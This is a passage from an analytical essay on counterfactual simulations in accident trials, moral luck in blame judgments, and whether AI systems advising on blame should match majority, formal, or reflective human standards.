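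"If the driver had not been speeding" is ambiguous in another way. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes causal counterfactuals, which make the change by intervention, from evidential ones, which treat it as evidence about other facts. An intervention sets the speed to 30 mph and leaves the driver as inattentive as before. But learning that a driver was keeping to the limit suggests a more careful person, who might have reacted in 0.7 seconds. With that reaction time, the driver stops after 22 metres and hits nobody.

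Kirfel and colleagues propose changing as little as possible, which here means reducing the speed only to the limit. Where there is no clear limit, they would use normal behaviour, judged by both what people usually do and what they should do. They also want the program to show several different alternatives, each labelled with its uncertainty. These rules make it harder to pick a convenient simulation, but they aren't neutral, because the smallest change in the example favours the driver.

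They would also restrict how simulations portray people. A pedestrian in a simulation should not have to predict the exact path of a speeding car or walk faster than a disability allows. If the reconstruction shows a teenager looking at a phone, the program might make the imagined teenager careless in other ways too, so they recommend featureless figures for the counterfactual scenes. Such figures might also make people less likely to believe a simulation because it looks realistic. Both sides should be able to use the program and rerun the other side's simulation with different assumptions.

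Kirfel and colleagues also suggest simulating a range of reasonable behaviour and measuring how far the defendant departed from it. This would make the "reasonable person" less vague. However, a range built from traffic data shows what drivers usually do. If most of them speed on a certain road, the court can't use the program to determine whether speeding there is reasonable.

The experiments on luck suggest that the choice of scene could affect verdicts. Reading about a harmless ending made people blame Ms Russel less for the deaths, relative to the lucky version of her, so a defence lawyer could show jurors a harmless ending to reduce blame. Whether this corrects a bias or creates one depends on how likely the harmless ending was. Small errors in the reconstruction can also matter. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) cites work on how unstable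 counterfactual predictions can be when something is slightly changed.

### What should a machine match?

Researchers who test language models often treat the majority's answer as correct, as Nie and colleagues did in MoCa and Zhang and colleagues did in HCR-Bench. This is reasonable for measuring how humanlike a model is, but it is harder to defend as a standard for advice, because the majority's answer depends on how the cases are presented. A model can match people who have seen only Ms Russel's case or people who have also seen Ms Miller's, but not both. Defenders of the standard could choose the presentation that fits the setting where the model will work. A jury sees a single case, so a model advising one would reproduce the effect of luck that most people reject when they compare the two cases.

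A formal standard avoids this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does not depend on how things turned out, so if the chance of a fatal flood was 5%, Ms Russel's blame for the deaths is at most 0.05 with either ending. Richens and colleagues likewise want machines to follow an explicit definition of harm. The best reply is that people still have to use their judgment before applying the formula, for example when they choose between the expert's 5% and Ms Russel's own belief that there would be no flood. The designers also defend their formulas by showing that they give intuitive answers in examples, and so still rely on ordinary judgment to test them.

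The remaining option is to reproduce the judgments people reach after reflection, which Kneer and Skoczeń favour for blame in court. Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* suggests that knowing how outcomes sway us should perhaps inform our judgments. Skoczeń goes further and treats reflective judgments as evidence about what the law should be. When 103 people compared the two botanists directly, 88% agreed that the two were equally blameworthy and 82% that they deserved equal punishment. Skoczeń concludes that the law should not limit credit to people whose change of heart succeeds.

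This target is unclear because nobody has settled what counts as reflection. The share of people who wanted equal punishment ranged from about half to more than four fifths, depending on the story and on whether they rated each person or said whether the two were equal. Comparison also doesn't always bring people closer to the law. Cheung and colleagues' participants judged the hired killer and the instigator side by side and still blamed the killer more. Someone who wants machines to follow reflective judgment has to accept that result or explain what kind of further reflection would have changed it.
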